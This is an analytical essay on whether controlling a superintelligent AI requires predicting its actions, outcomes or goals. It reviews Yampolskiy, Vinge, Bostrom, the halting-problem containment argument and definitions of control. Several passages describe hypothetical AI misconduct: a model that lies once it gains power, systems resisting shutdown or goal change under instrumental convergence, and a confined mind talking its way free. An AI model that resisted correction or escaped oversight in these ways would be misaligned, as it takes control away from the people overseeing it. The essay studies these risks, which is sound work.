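# Whether humans must predict a superintelligent AI, or know its goals, to control it

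## The argument from unpredictability and the ways to answer it

The argument from unpredictability is a line of reasoning in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing harm. Its conclusion is that people could not keep control of a machine far more intelligent than themselves. Reduced to three lines, it runs:

1. Nobody can control a system without predicting it.
2. Nobody can predict a superintelligence.
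3. So nobody can control a superintelligence.

In this dispute, a superintelligence is a system that outperforms the best humans in practically every cognitive task. An example would be a single system that diagnosed better than the best doctors, did better physics than the best physicists, and outperformed the best people at nearly all other mental work. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because it only plays chess. Control is the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and controlling a system means being able to make it serve those goals.

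In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Roman Yampolskiy published a version of the argument. He concluded from the second premise that unpredictability "will forever make 100% safe AI an impossibility", though he added that people can still strive for safer AI. The argument's conclusion follows from its two premises if "predict" means the same thing in both. But the word has at least three relevant meanings, and the premises are not equally believable under each.

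### Predicting actions, outcomes and goals

Suppose a patient who knows nothing about surgery goes to a surgeon for an artificial knee. She might still ask which cuts the surgeon will make and in what order, or whether she will walk without pain afterwards. She might also ask what the surgeon is trying to achieve, which could be her recovery, an early finish or the sale of a particular brand of implant.

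Saying which cuts a surgeon will make requires action prediction, which means saying in advance which specific steps a person or system will take. The claim that nobody can predict a superintelligence is best supported for this kind of prediction. Yampolskiy offers a short proof that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its ultimate goals. Yet control does not seem to require action prediction. The patient cannot name a single cut in advance, but she sets the goal, and with a competent surgeon she gets her knee fixed. Medical licensing, the courts and the surgeon's conscience may account for some of her success, but none of them works by forecasting cuts either. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, in an essay for an Open Philanthropy prize contest, agree that AI safety does not require forecasting every output, and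 add that a system whose every output people could forecast would have lost its purpose.

Outcome prediction means saying in advance what state of affairs will come about, without knowing the steps, such as whether a patient will walk without pain after a knee operation. The claim that control requires prediction is much harder to deny when it means prediction of this kind. A patient who has no idea whether such operations tend to mend knees or ruin them is gambling. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum state the requirement in terms of outcomes. They hold that safety research has to find out whether what a system brings about will fall inside a "target set" of acceptable outcomes, which could be as modest as human survival or as narrow as the system's not lying to its operators.

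But the other premise then needs separate support, because a patient's inability to predict the surgeon's cuts is no evidence that the patient can't predict how the knee will turn out. In *Belief in Intelligence*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) gives the example of a friend driving a visitor to the airport through a city the visitor doesn't know. To predict that she will get there in time, the visitor has to believe that the friend wants her to catch the flight, plans well enough to get her there and knows the roads. Likewise, to predict recovery, the patient has to believe that the surgeon wants the patient to recover, has the skill and knows enough about this particular body, but doesn't have to predict any of the cuts.

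One of those conditions concerns what the surgeon wants, so relying on it takes goal prediction, which means saying in advance what someone or something will pursue. If the surgeon has a private arrangement with an implant maker, the patient has misjudged the surgeon's goal, and the skill she was counting on serves somebody else. So control plausibly requires prediction in this sense too. It is less clear that high intelligence makes goals unpredictable. In *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares observe that minds which predict the world well will come to agree, since there is only one world to check against, while minds which are good at steering the world toward outcomes may aim for very different ones. Learning that a system is brilliant therefore tells us next to nothing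 about its goals. Someone might still discover them by other means, although a brilliant system with something to hide could presumably hide it better.

People who hold that an AI's goals are unknowable tend to argue from the limits of what testing can show. The philosopher Marcus Arvan did so in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 opinion article in Scientific American. He compared a language model that has learned to tell humans the truth with one that has learned to tell the truth until it gains power on a certain date, and to lie from then on. Every observation up to that date fits both. The example is troubling, but it does not depend on the model being smarter than a person. If the argument succeeds, it also counts against trusting ordinary systems.

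The three lines prove their conclusion only if "predict" means the same thing in both premises. Someone who defends line 1 by saying that the patient needs to know how her knee will turn out, and line 2 by saying that the cuts are unforeseeable, is using the word in two senses, which philosophers call equivocation. The argument still works if its defenders can show that a superintelligence's goals, or the outcomes it produces, are also unpredictable, but that is harder than showing that its moves are unpredictable.

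A related mistake is to treat imperfect prediction as no prediction. Yampolskiy rules out precise and consistent prediction but allows that statistical forecasts can beat chance. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum likewise concede that their main argument against prediction does not rule out probabilistic forecasts. The patient has only good odds, but most people would still say that she controls what happens to her knee in the sense that matters to her. Whether good odds are enough when human survival is at stake is a separate dispute. Yampolskiy (2020) says in *On Controllability of AI* that there is no such thing as partial safety for dangers of that size.

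### Terminal goals, subgoals and the objectives people write down

The word "goal" is as imprecise as "predict". A terminal goal is what a system pursues for its own sake. A subgoal, which many writers call an instrumental goal, is what it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. For a conscientious surgeon, the patient's recovery is a terminal goal and steady blood pressure during the operation is a subgoal. A surgeon who cared only about the fee would also want steady blood pressure, so an observer cannot infer the terminal goal from the subgoal. Yampolskiy expects the same to be true of machines in general, because he thinks terminal goals can be completely arbitrary while all sufficiently intelligent agents converge on the same subgoals.

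The specified objective is the goal, reward or cost function that the designers wrote down. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) imagined a bottle factory that is programmed for maximum productivity. The owner may go bankrupt making bottles he cannot sell before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. This can happen without any malfunction, because the program maximizes the number of bottles rather than the profit the owner wanted.

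A learned goal is the goal a trained system actually pursues, which may differ from the specified objective. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give the example of a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. It becomes good at the task, and everyone assumes it has learned to seek the square. But it has actually learned to prefer red ground, and when it gets out into the world and comes across some red paint, it starts to cover the ground with it. The engineers knew the specified objective but not the learned goal. Similarly, the developers of today's AI systems know exactly what error function training minimises, but that function, as Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum remark, is uninteresting as a guide to what the system will do.

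Errors can enter when people write down what they want, as in the bottle factory, and when the system learns from what they wrote, as with the robot. Both could happen in a hospital that pays its surgeons by the share of patients who are alive a month after the operation. That share is close to a measure of good care but not the same thing, and a surgeon who has worked under the scheme for ten years may have learned to turn the sickest patients away.

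### Wiener's warning and Vinge's wall

Wiener's bottle factory comes from a lecture he gave in Chicago in December 1959, which *Science* printed the following May. Wiener taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He argued against the popular, reassuring belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it and must therefore always remain under human control. His counterexample was a type of checkers program that reviewed past games and adjusted the weights in its own strategy. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, such a program could beat its programmer with tactics that nobody had foreseen.

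Wiener allowed that people may well be able to understand every element of a machine's behaviour eventually, but their understanding may come too late. This can happen even if the machine is no cleverer than its operator, because it can act faster than he can respond, as when a car hits a wall before the driver's senses have told him to brake. An off switch does not solve the problem, since the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because his nerves do not report the position of his limbs.

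He therefore warned that if people use a machine "with whose operation we cannot efficiently interfere once we have started it", they had better be sure they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

The knee patient is in this position once the anaesthetic takes hold. She cannot interfere, and she would not know when to. She exercised whatever control she has beforehand, when she chose the surgeon and agreed on what the operation was for. Wiener accepted something close to the second line of the argument, at least for actions and at machine speed. He concluded that control would depend mainly on the purpose given to the machine, not that it was hopeless. But he was not optimistic. He wrote that people want a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and that "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together".

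Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into this problem when he tried to write a story similar to one he had long planned, about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else". The wiki entry *Vinge's Law* reproduces Vinge's account. To work out what a far cleverer character would do, an author would have to be that clever himself. Yudkowsky and others have since generalized this into Vinge's principle, under which a less capable agent in a sufficiently complex domain cannot predict the exact actions of a more capable one, even if it knows that agent's goals.

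Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, written for a NASA symposium, extended the difficulty from characters to history. He argued that once machines surpass human intelligence, "our models must be discarded", and writers who try to look beyond that point meet "an opaque wall across the future". He was equally pessimistic about control, calling confinement "intrinsically impractical". He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner would surely come up with helpful advice that would also set them free. He also doubted that building strict rules into the machine's mind would work, because rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

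So far this is Wiener's problem of speed. Vinge thought a mind of a different quality was the more instructive case, and he asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of a dog's life, would ever reach a human insight. More time to study the machine would help Wiener's operator but not the dog.

### Four positions

Recent writers part company over which of the three lines to accept, and over what follows if one of them falls.

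Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds that control is impossible. He says humanity cannot fully "remain safely in control while benefiting from a superior form of intelligence" and can at best hope for safer AI.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that prediction is the basic problem of AI safety. They consider it more basic than alignment, the task of building systems whose values match our own, because knowing that a system is aligned means predicting what it will work towards. They suspect that the prediction problem may be insoluble, but say they have no formal proof.

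Yudkowsky and Soares reject the second line for outcomes. They write in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* that as a system gets smarter, its exact moves become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will reach whatever outcome it is steering toward. They see this as the danger if people have not chosen that outcome.

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, expects people to direct superintelligent systems as a manager directs able staff. "We're going to be their boss", he said at an Nvidia conference in March 2025 (Shibu 2025, *'We're Going to Be Their Boss'*). In an earlier post, quoted in The Decoder's *'Apex species'*, he called the machine a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member" whose goals humans would set.

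## What can be predicted about a more capable system

### Vinge's principle and the chess case

The usual illustration of Vinge's principle is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. If a club player could predict Deep Blue's exact move in every position, he could play those moves himself and do as well against Kasparov as the machine did. Since he can't play that well, he can't predict all of its moves. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in an online encyclopedia about AI alignment, applies the same reasoning to the builders of such a machine. By writing a program that plays better than any human, they give up the ability to predict its exact moves without a machine's help.

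A reader of that entry objected that anyone could work out Deep Blue's next move by going through its program with pencil and paper. This is true in principle, but Deep Blue could examine about 200 million positions a second, and a person who examined one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its search. Someone who ran a second copy of the program would get the answer in time, but only because a machine did the calculation. Vinge's principle is therefore a claim about what a less capable mind can foresee with its own resources, and it doesn't imply that the moves are unknowable.

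The club player can still be nearly certain that he will lose. Chess federations use the Elo formula to turn a difference in rating into an expected result. If the stronger player's rating is D points higher, his expected score per game, with one point for a win and half a point for a draw, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 800 points above his opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−800/400)), or about 0.99 points per game. Over a hundred games he should collect about 99 points, compared with about 76 if the gap were 200 points and 50 if there were no gap. So as the gap widens, the weaker player can be more certain of the result, even though he gets no better at predicting the moves that produce it.

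This can seem paradoxical, since the result of a game follows from its moves. If Anyone Builds It explains that the rules of chess settle the consequences of every move, but no player can see all of them. If a much stronger player makes a surprising move, that is evidence the move is better than it looks. A different machine could pick its moves at random, using the probabilities the club player would assign to Deep Blue's options. His forecast of the next move would be the same for both machines, but he would expect to beat the random one because its surprising moves would mostly be bad.

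*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that this kind of uncertainty appears wherever an AI system becomes more capable than people in its domain, so it can arise without a superintelligence.

The chess case is less reassuring than it looks. The club player is predicting his own defeat, and his forecast of 0.99, like the patient's forecast about her knee, depends on knowing what the other party wants. Chess players know this because winning is the point of the game. The forecast also depends on ratings, which summarise a long record of games, and no such record exists for a superintelligence.

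### Where the principle stops, and where it gets worse

Vinge's principle does not hold in very simple domains. Most adults can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly, and two perfect players always draw, however intelligent they are. Yampolskiy accepts that people can check the source code of a fixed noughts-and-crosses program line by line, and he calls such a program fully controllable.

The domain also has to be closed. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical noughts-and-crosses machine that uses its own transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet, and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent. The game is still simple, but the machine can now act in the real world, which is much more complex. A safe-looking task therefore does not by itself make a capable system predictable.

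A system is cognitively uncontainable for people if they cannot think of all the strategies it might use. Even a system less capable than a person can be uncontainable in this sense, because it may search among options that people find hard to handle. Being surprised by a machine is therefore weak evidence that it is intelligent.

In strong cognitive uncontainability, which is worse, the system knows facts that people don't and uses them in strategies that people would not recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance. Arbital gives the example of somebody in the eleventh century who wants to cool a house. He would understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces, but not a sketch of an air conditioner, because he lacks the physics to see why it would work.

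How often people would be in that position with a superintelligence depends on how well they understand the domain it is acting in. In the debate Yampolskiy surveys, one side points to human psychology, which is complicated, poorly understood and full of weaknesses that surprised people when first exploited. The other side points to chemistry, where people know the rules well enough to be confident that no agent, however clever, could turn lead into gold with ordinary reagents. Both sides seem right about their own examples, which suggests that a superintelligence would be least predictable when its plans depend on influencing people. Those are also the plans its overseers would most want to foresee.

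### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turned Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction, a form of argument that assumes the opposite of a claim and derives an absurdity from it. Yampolskiy's proof has five steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions.
3. So that person is as smart as the superintelligence.
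4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
5. So the supposition is false, and no person can accurately predict its decisions.

If the first step means that the person can predict every decision exactly, the third step is plausible, since someone who can match a system decision for decision seems to be its equal. If it means only that the person can predict some decisions, the third step fails. A beginner can often predict that a grandmaster will recapture a queen without being a grandmaster himself. So the proof shows that each person will be unable to predict some of a superintelligence's decisions. It doesn't show that nobody can predict any of them, or that the harmful ones are among the unpredictable ones.

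The second step also needs a limit on outside help. A person with a chess engine on his phone can name a grandmaster-beating move in every position, but nobody would call him a better player than the grandmaster. The proof doesn't settle what people could predict with help from other machines, although they would then have to trust those machines.

The proof also does not carry over from actions to outcomes. If its first step were about outcomes instead of decisions, its second would have to say that a person who can predict an outcome can bring it about himself. But a club player can predict that Deep Blue will beat Kasparov without being able to beat Kasparov himself. Yampolskiy does not claim otherwise. He says that Deep Blue's developers could predict that it would try to win, and that it did win. He also reports work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on physical processes that nobody can predict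 in detail without running through every step, but that become predictable when described coarsely enough.

The proof also allows for probabilistic predictions. Yampolskiy suggests measuring unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, which is how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. As a rule of thumb, he says, surprise grows with the difference in intelligence between the observer and the system. This makes unpredictability a matter of degree, which fits badly with the idea that nobody can predict anything about a smarter system.

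People who cannot predict a system's plans may still be able to check them. A chess player who could never have found a forced checkmate in five moves can often confirm one by working through the possible replies. If a superintelligence had to submit its plans for approval, checking them would likewise be easier for its overseers than inventing them. But overseers can only check for dangers they know about. An eleventh-century householder given a sketch of an air conditioner could check it for gunpowder only if he knew what gunpowder was.

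### Ruling things out

A forecast can be useful even if it only rules out some of the things a system might do. The loosest bounds of this kind come from physics and mathematics. In *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, Fox (2024) says he believes that no machine, however intelligent, will ever break the laws of physics or compute anything that an ordinary computer could not compute with unlimited time and memory. These bounds leave enormous room for harm. Tighter bounds would require knowing what a superintelligence could do in practice, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) lists as an open question whether, and when, anyone can predict that.

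Observing a system's past behaviour sometimes allows tighter bounds on what it will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how well observers can predict an AI's decisions in a new setting. They assume that the AI chooses whatever it expects to produce the most of some measured quantity, and that it is right about the effects of its decisions in the setting where people observe it. They call the AI weakly predictable in the new setting if observers can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if observers can rule out all but one.

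Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments. It knows exactly how well each works on its current patients, whose blood pressure also affects the result. A hospital now wants to use it for patients taking a second drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Bellot and colleagues construct two world models, or internal pictures of how treatments, blood pressure and results depend on each other, that both fit every observation of the AI so far. In the first, 80 per cent of the new patients do well on treatment 1 and 20 per cent on treatment 0. In the second, the figures are 40 per cent and 80 per cent. The AI will choose treatment 1 if it has the first model and treatment 0 if it has the second, and nobody can tell from its record which one it has.

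The observations still narrow the range of preferences the AI could have. Before them, its preference could have been as low as −1, on a scale where positive numbers favour treatment 1 and negative numbers favour treatment 0. Now it cannot be lower than −0.4. If that lower limit were above zero, the observers could rule out treatment 0. Roughly speaking, this is more likely if the condition that defines the new setting was already common in the old one. A developer who wants predictable behaviour therefore has a reason to test a system under conditions close to those in which people will use it.

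Prediction fails in this example because the observers don't know how the AI thinks the world works. They do know what it is trying to maximise, and the failure doesn't depend on the AI being smarter than they are. The result partly supports the argument from unpredictability, because it shows that exact prediction can fail long before superintelligence. It also partly undermines the argument, because observers can prove some limits on the AI's behaviour without predicting it exactly.

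### Prediction and world models

Hellrigel-Holderbaum argues that every increase in an AI system's intelligence makes its actions harder to predict, and that prediction becomes impossible once the system is sufficiently more intelligent than the observer. His argument relies on world models. An agent can only act well in a complicated environment if it has a good model of that environment, so more intelligent agents have better models. To predict what such an agent will do, an observer has to capture the agent's model as well as its goals. A less intelligent observer would have to use its own worse model to reproduce the agent's better one.

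He finds it implausible that the observer could make up for a worse model by thinking faster or more efficiently, because the pressures that make a system more intelligent also tend to make it fast and efficient, and artificial neural networks are already much faster than people.

A more basic difficulty is that an observer with a worse overall model of the world may still have a good model of one agent. A chess coach may lose every game to her pupil and still know that he always answers a certain opening in the same way, or that he offers a draw when he is tired. She can predict these things because she knows the pupil well, even if she knows less chess than he does. Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument makes it plausible that exact prediction gets harder on average as systems improve. This is a weaker claim than that exact prediction is impossible, but it is more useful in practice.

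### The halting problem

Another argument for unpredictability comes from computability theory, the mathematical study of what computer programs can and cannot work out. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) uses this result to argue that nobody can build a perfect test for dangerous AI.

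Suppose an algorithm could always determine correctly whether running a given program on a given input would harm people. It could then be used to determine whether any program T ever stops. A new program would first run T in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then harm people. This new program would be harmful if and only if T stops, so testing it for harm would show whether T stops. That would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no algorithm can do, so the algorithm for detecting harm cannot exist.

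The harmful program in this proof is only two instructions long, so nothing in the proof is about intelligence. To connect the result with superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent machine could run any program, and that its input could be as complicated as the state of the world. Deciding whether such a machine is safe would then involve deciding whether arbitrary programs are safe.

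Most critics focus their objections on the word "arbitrary". Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that, by the same reasoning, no general test can tell whether a program will always behave like a calculator, since one could write a program that adds correctly until T stops and makes mistakes afterwards. Yet engineers build reliable calculators. They do it by writing a particular program, designed so that they can understand it, rather than by testing arbitrary programs.

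Jaime Sevilla and John Burden, of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, made the same reply. Their *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) compares the result to the fact that no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, even though people can prove particular ones, such as Pythagoras' theorem. It also mentions that researchers have mathematically proved the correctness of software as complex as an operating system.

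Another way around the theorem is to use a test that approves only the programs it can prove harmless and rejects all others. It would never approve a harmful program, but it would reject some harmless ones, and it might reject every program capable enough to be useful. Turing's result doesn't forbid such a test, because it concerns tests that always answer yes or no and are always right.

Alfonseca and colleagues argue that existing methods of proof work only for highly restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They think those restrictions would defeat the purpose of a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. In their CSER response, Sevilla and Burden answer that an AI could surpass people at every task they normally face without running arbitrary programs. A person with paper and pencil could also carry out the steps of any program, but people choose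 which calculations to do for reasons, and nobody calls them unpredictable in principle. Sevilla and Burden do concede that complex programs can be unpredictable in practice, and they call this a great potential source of risk.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have reservations about their own calculator reply, because they think the ability to run any program is a plausible feature of high intelligence. They point to a demonstration that language models have this ability once they can use an external memory. They therefore want the builders of such a system to show that its harmful behaviour does not depend on arbitrary computations. This is reasonable, but the evidence would concern a particular design, and the halting problem doesn't show that nobody could provide it.

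Alfonseca and colleagues allow for tests with an error rate that is arbitrarily small but never zero. They add that people already run billions of programs without any formal guarantee of safety, and that nothing terrible has happened. They doubt whether this practical confidence would extend to a superintelligence. That doubt is fair, but it no longer rests on the theorem.

Later writers have restated the argument using a more general result, Rice's theorem, which applies to many properties besides harm. Under this theorem, no procedure can tell for every program whether it has a given property, if that property depends only on the program's output for each input and some programs have it while others don't. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) adds Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent mathematical framework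 rich enough to describe such a system will contain true statements it cannot prove. Some truths about the safety of AI systems would be among them. But the existence of unprovable truths does not mean that the safety of a given system is unprovable, just as it does not mean that Pythagoras' theorem is unprovable.

Fox argues that Rice's theorem does not generally cover the traits people want in a machine, such as being moral or contained, so it does not follow that deciding whether a machine has them is logically impossible. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept that the theorem applies. Since no one can test an arbitrary finished model for alignment, they want developers to build a guarantee of alignment into the architecture from the start, together with a constraint that makes the system always stop after finitely many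 steps. Whether anyone can build a superintelligence this way is an open engineering question.

### The self-prediction argument

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum wanted an argument that would apply to a particular intelligent system, and not merely to tests that have to work for every program. Their argument is about deliberation, the process of making up one's mind by weighing reasons. A safety-prediction algorithm, in their terms, is a procedure that tells people whether what a system does will fall within the target set of acceptable outcomes. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue as follows:

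1. No intelligent system can predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
2. If a safety-prediction algorithm exists for a sufficiently intelligent system, the system could use it to predict with certainty the results of those deliberations that bear on harm.
3. So no such algorithm exists.

Here, "predict" means to know the result before deliberating. The first premise rests on the intuition that a thinker has to go through the reasons to find out which conclusion they support. This is compatible with thinking following physical laws. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum allow that an outsider who knew somebody's brain in enough detail might predict whether he will have pasta or ratatouille for dinner. But the person himself would need far more computation to work out his choice from his brain states than to simply choose.

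They support the second premise with three claims. A safety-prediction algorithm would reveal the results of the deliberations that matter for safety. A sufficiently intelligent system can use any procedure that is sufficiently simpler than itself. The algorithm must be simpler than the system it predicts. If all three hold, the system could run the algorithm on itself and learn its decision before deliberating.

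Each of the three can be resisted. The algorithm could be more complicated than the system, as long as it was not intelligent enough to need another algorithm to predict it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the existence of such a "stupid but complex" predictor purely stipulative. Developers could also prevent the system from running the algorithm or from seeing its own source code. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider this ad hoc, since nobody knows how to build a flexible learner that cannot learn one relatively simple thing.

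The objection they take most seriously is that safety may not require certainty. People constantly predict their own decisions with high confidence. A person may know, without having thought about it, that he will not have ice cream after dinner. The first premise would be implausible if it were about high probability, so they exempt probabilistic forecasts from the argument. Given the stakes, they ask that any such forecast come with a provable margin of error, and say that no reliable method provides one for the kinds of systems likely to become generally intelligent. They also suspect an obstacle in Conant and Ashby's theorem that a good controller must be a model of the system it controls.

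This concession already greatly weakens the argument, which may not even show that certainty is impossible. The first premise is plausible if it means that no thinker can know all its conclusions in advance, but the argument needs the stronger claim that no thinker can know in advance any conclusion about whether to do harm. A surgeon facing a difficult knee operation does not know which technique she will choose until she has weighed the reasons, but she knows before she starts that she will not amputate the healthy leg. Even if she is only nearly certain of this, her uncertainty about the technique gives her no reason to doubt it.

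A safety guarantee may also not depend on how the system deliberates. If a program can only output legal chess moves, its developers can be certain that it will never send an email, whatever it concludes about sending emails, and the program would think about chess for just as long if it learned this. As with the noughts-and-crosses machine, the guarantee holds only if the program has no other way to affect the world. That condition may be very hard to secure for a superintelligence, but because of the system's power rather than any logical feature of thought.

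### Bostrom's three grounds for prediction

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could go together with almost any terminal goal. He still thinks people might predict a superintelligence's motivation on three grounds. Its designers may be competent enough to give it the goals they intend, it may inherit its motivation from a human being, and it may share reasons for acting with systems that have very different goals.

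If designers succeed in building a system that stably pursues a goal they set, anyone who knows the goal can predict that the system will pursue it. More intelligence makes this prediction stronger, as it does in chess. In an earlier comment on Vinge, which Yampolskiy quotes, Bostrom suggested that one could predict the far future by working out what values the creators of the first superintelligence will have. Of the bases for prediction, this one lets us predict the most, since it covers the system's goal and, if the system is capable enough, the outcome, but it also requires the strongest assumption, that the designers get the goal they wanted. They did not in Wiener's bottle factory example or in the case of the robot that learned to like red ground.

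Inheritance applies to a digital mind created directly from a human template, for instance by scanning a brain in great detail and running the result on a computer. Such a mind might keep the motives of the person it came from, even after later improvements made it superintelligent. People know a good deal about human motives, so they would have a starting point for predicting the mind's behavior, though some humans have terrible motives. Bostrom cautions that the copying process or the later improvements could corrupt the mind's values. Inheritance also offers little help in predicting systems that aren't copied from a brain. A system that learns from human writing may resemble people in some ways, but this is not the kind of inheritance Bostrom describes.

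Bostrom's remaining ground for prediction applies even when a system's terminal goal is unknown. Some subgoals are useful for reaching almost any terminal goal, so a wide range of intelligent systems would probably adopt them. Bostrom calls this the instrumental convergence thesis, and he discusses five such subgoals. A system with a goal for the future has a reason to keep existing until then. It also has a reason to stop others from changing its terminal goals, since it is less likely to achieve its present goals if it no longer has them. The other three subgoals are becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources. Bostrom thinks this method becomes more useful as a system becomes more intelligent, because a more intelligent system is more likely to recognize its reasons for pursuing these subgoals.

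He predicts from this that a superintelligence without serious rivals would, for a very wide range of terminal goals, send out self-copying probes and spread through space in a growing sphere. Even a system that cared only about one small region could use distant matter to build computers and defences for it. He predicts this outcome without specifying any individual step or knowing what the system wants.

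But these subgoals have exceptions. A system might change its own terminal goals to make its promises credible to others, or to save the storage space taken up by a part of those goals that will almost never matter. If it can get reliable advice from someone else, it may have little use for more intelligence. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A system that arrives after its rivals have taken the available resources may not gain much by seeking more.

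It is also unclear how many goals the thesis covers. The case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future. A system that only wanted to finish a calculation in the next ten seconds would have little reason to survive beyond that. Estimating how likely a superintelligence is to seek survival or resources requires knowing which goals it is likely to have and what choices it will face, which the thesis doesn't specify.

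Observers who know that a system has a convergent subgoal can still predict little about what it will do next. Bostrom warns that a superintelligence might pursue such a subgoal by clever and counterintuitive means, perhaps using physical phenomena that nobody has discovered. He claims only that it would pursue the subgoals and use them to serve its terminal goal. Similarly, a person can predict that a rival company will try to raise money without knowing which bank it will call.

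Most of what can be predicted on this basis is unwelcome. A system whose only terminal goal is to calculate the decimals of pi would have reasons to gather computing power and to stop people from switching it off or giving it another goal. It would cooperate with people while that got it more decimals. If it came to expect more decimals from eliminating them, Bostrom writes, its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". An observer who knew the terminal goal could predict this change in general terms, but to predict when it would happen, they would also need to know what the system believed about its chances of success.

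## What control is and how much knowledge it needs

People control many things that they predict badly. A thermostat, for example, keeps an office warm all winter without any forecast of who will leave a window open. The argument from unpredictability, however, starts from the claim that nobody can control a system without predicting it. Whether people could control a superintelligence in a way similar to the thermostat example depends on what counts as control and how much a controller has to know.

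### Definitions of control

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them, and adds that the result must not be a foregone conclusion. Nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A lottery winner doesn't control the draw either, because he couldn't win reliably.

On this account, being in control takes four things. A person must be able to set goals and replace them when they fail. Whatever he uses to reach those goals needs a working control loop, which senses what is happening, decides what to do, intervenes, and repeats. It also needs enough capacity to deal with obstacles. Finally, if parts of it have goals of their own, those goals must fit well enough with his, though the fit can be loose. A delivery driver can want to learn the guitar, for example, as long as he practises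 after work.

The control loop requires some prediction, even though prediction is not on this list, because choosing a good intervention requires some idea of what it will do.

In *Elbow Room* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett defined control as follows: A controls B if A can drive B into whichever of B's normal states A wants. Someone flying a model aeroplane by radio controls it in this sense if she can make it climb, turn or land when she likes. She doesn't need to forecast every gust, because she can see what the plane does after each movement of the stick. Dennett's definition is close to what people usually mean by controlling an AI. Chin and colleagues ask the broader question of whether people get what they set out to get.

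A third account comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, where a machine may act with nobody operating it. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018) give two necessary conditions for such a machine to remain under human control. Under the tracking condition, it must be able to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts about its environment. Under the tracing condition, its actions must always be traceable to at least one human who helped to design or operate it.

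Suppose a weapon calls off an attack because a school bus has driven into the target area. If its commanders' moral reasons required that, the weapon has tracked those reasons, even if no commander was watching or had thought about school buses. So tracking does not require predicting the machine's actions, although somebody needs grounds for believing that it will respond to the right reasons. Tracing does less to help people steer a machine. Even if investigators could trace every disaster it caused to a named engineer, the machine could still be out of control in Dennett's sense.

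Yampolskiy distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car, "Please stop the car!" Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over where stopping is safe. Under aligned control, it infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, it takes the passenger to the gym without waiting for an order, because it thinks he needs the exercise. Yampolskiy argues that none of the four can provide both safety and control with complete certainty.

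His case against explicit control is a paradox. If someone orders a machine to disobey, it can't obey the order without disobeying it. This proves that no machine can obey every order people can put into words. It doesn't show that people can't achieve attainable goals, because obeying that order was never attainable. His argument is stronger for delegated control, where he says the AI is in charge. The passenger at the gym did not set the goal, so he isn't in control on Chin and colleagues' definition either, even if the exercise is good for him.

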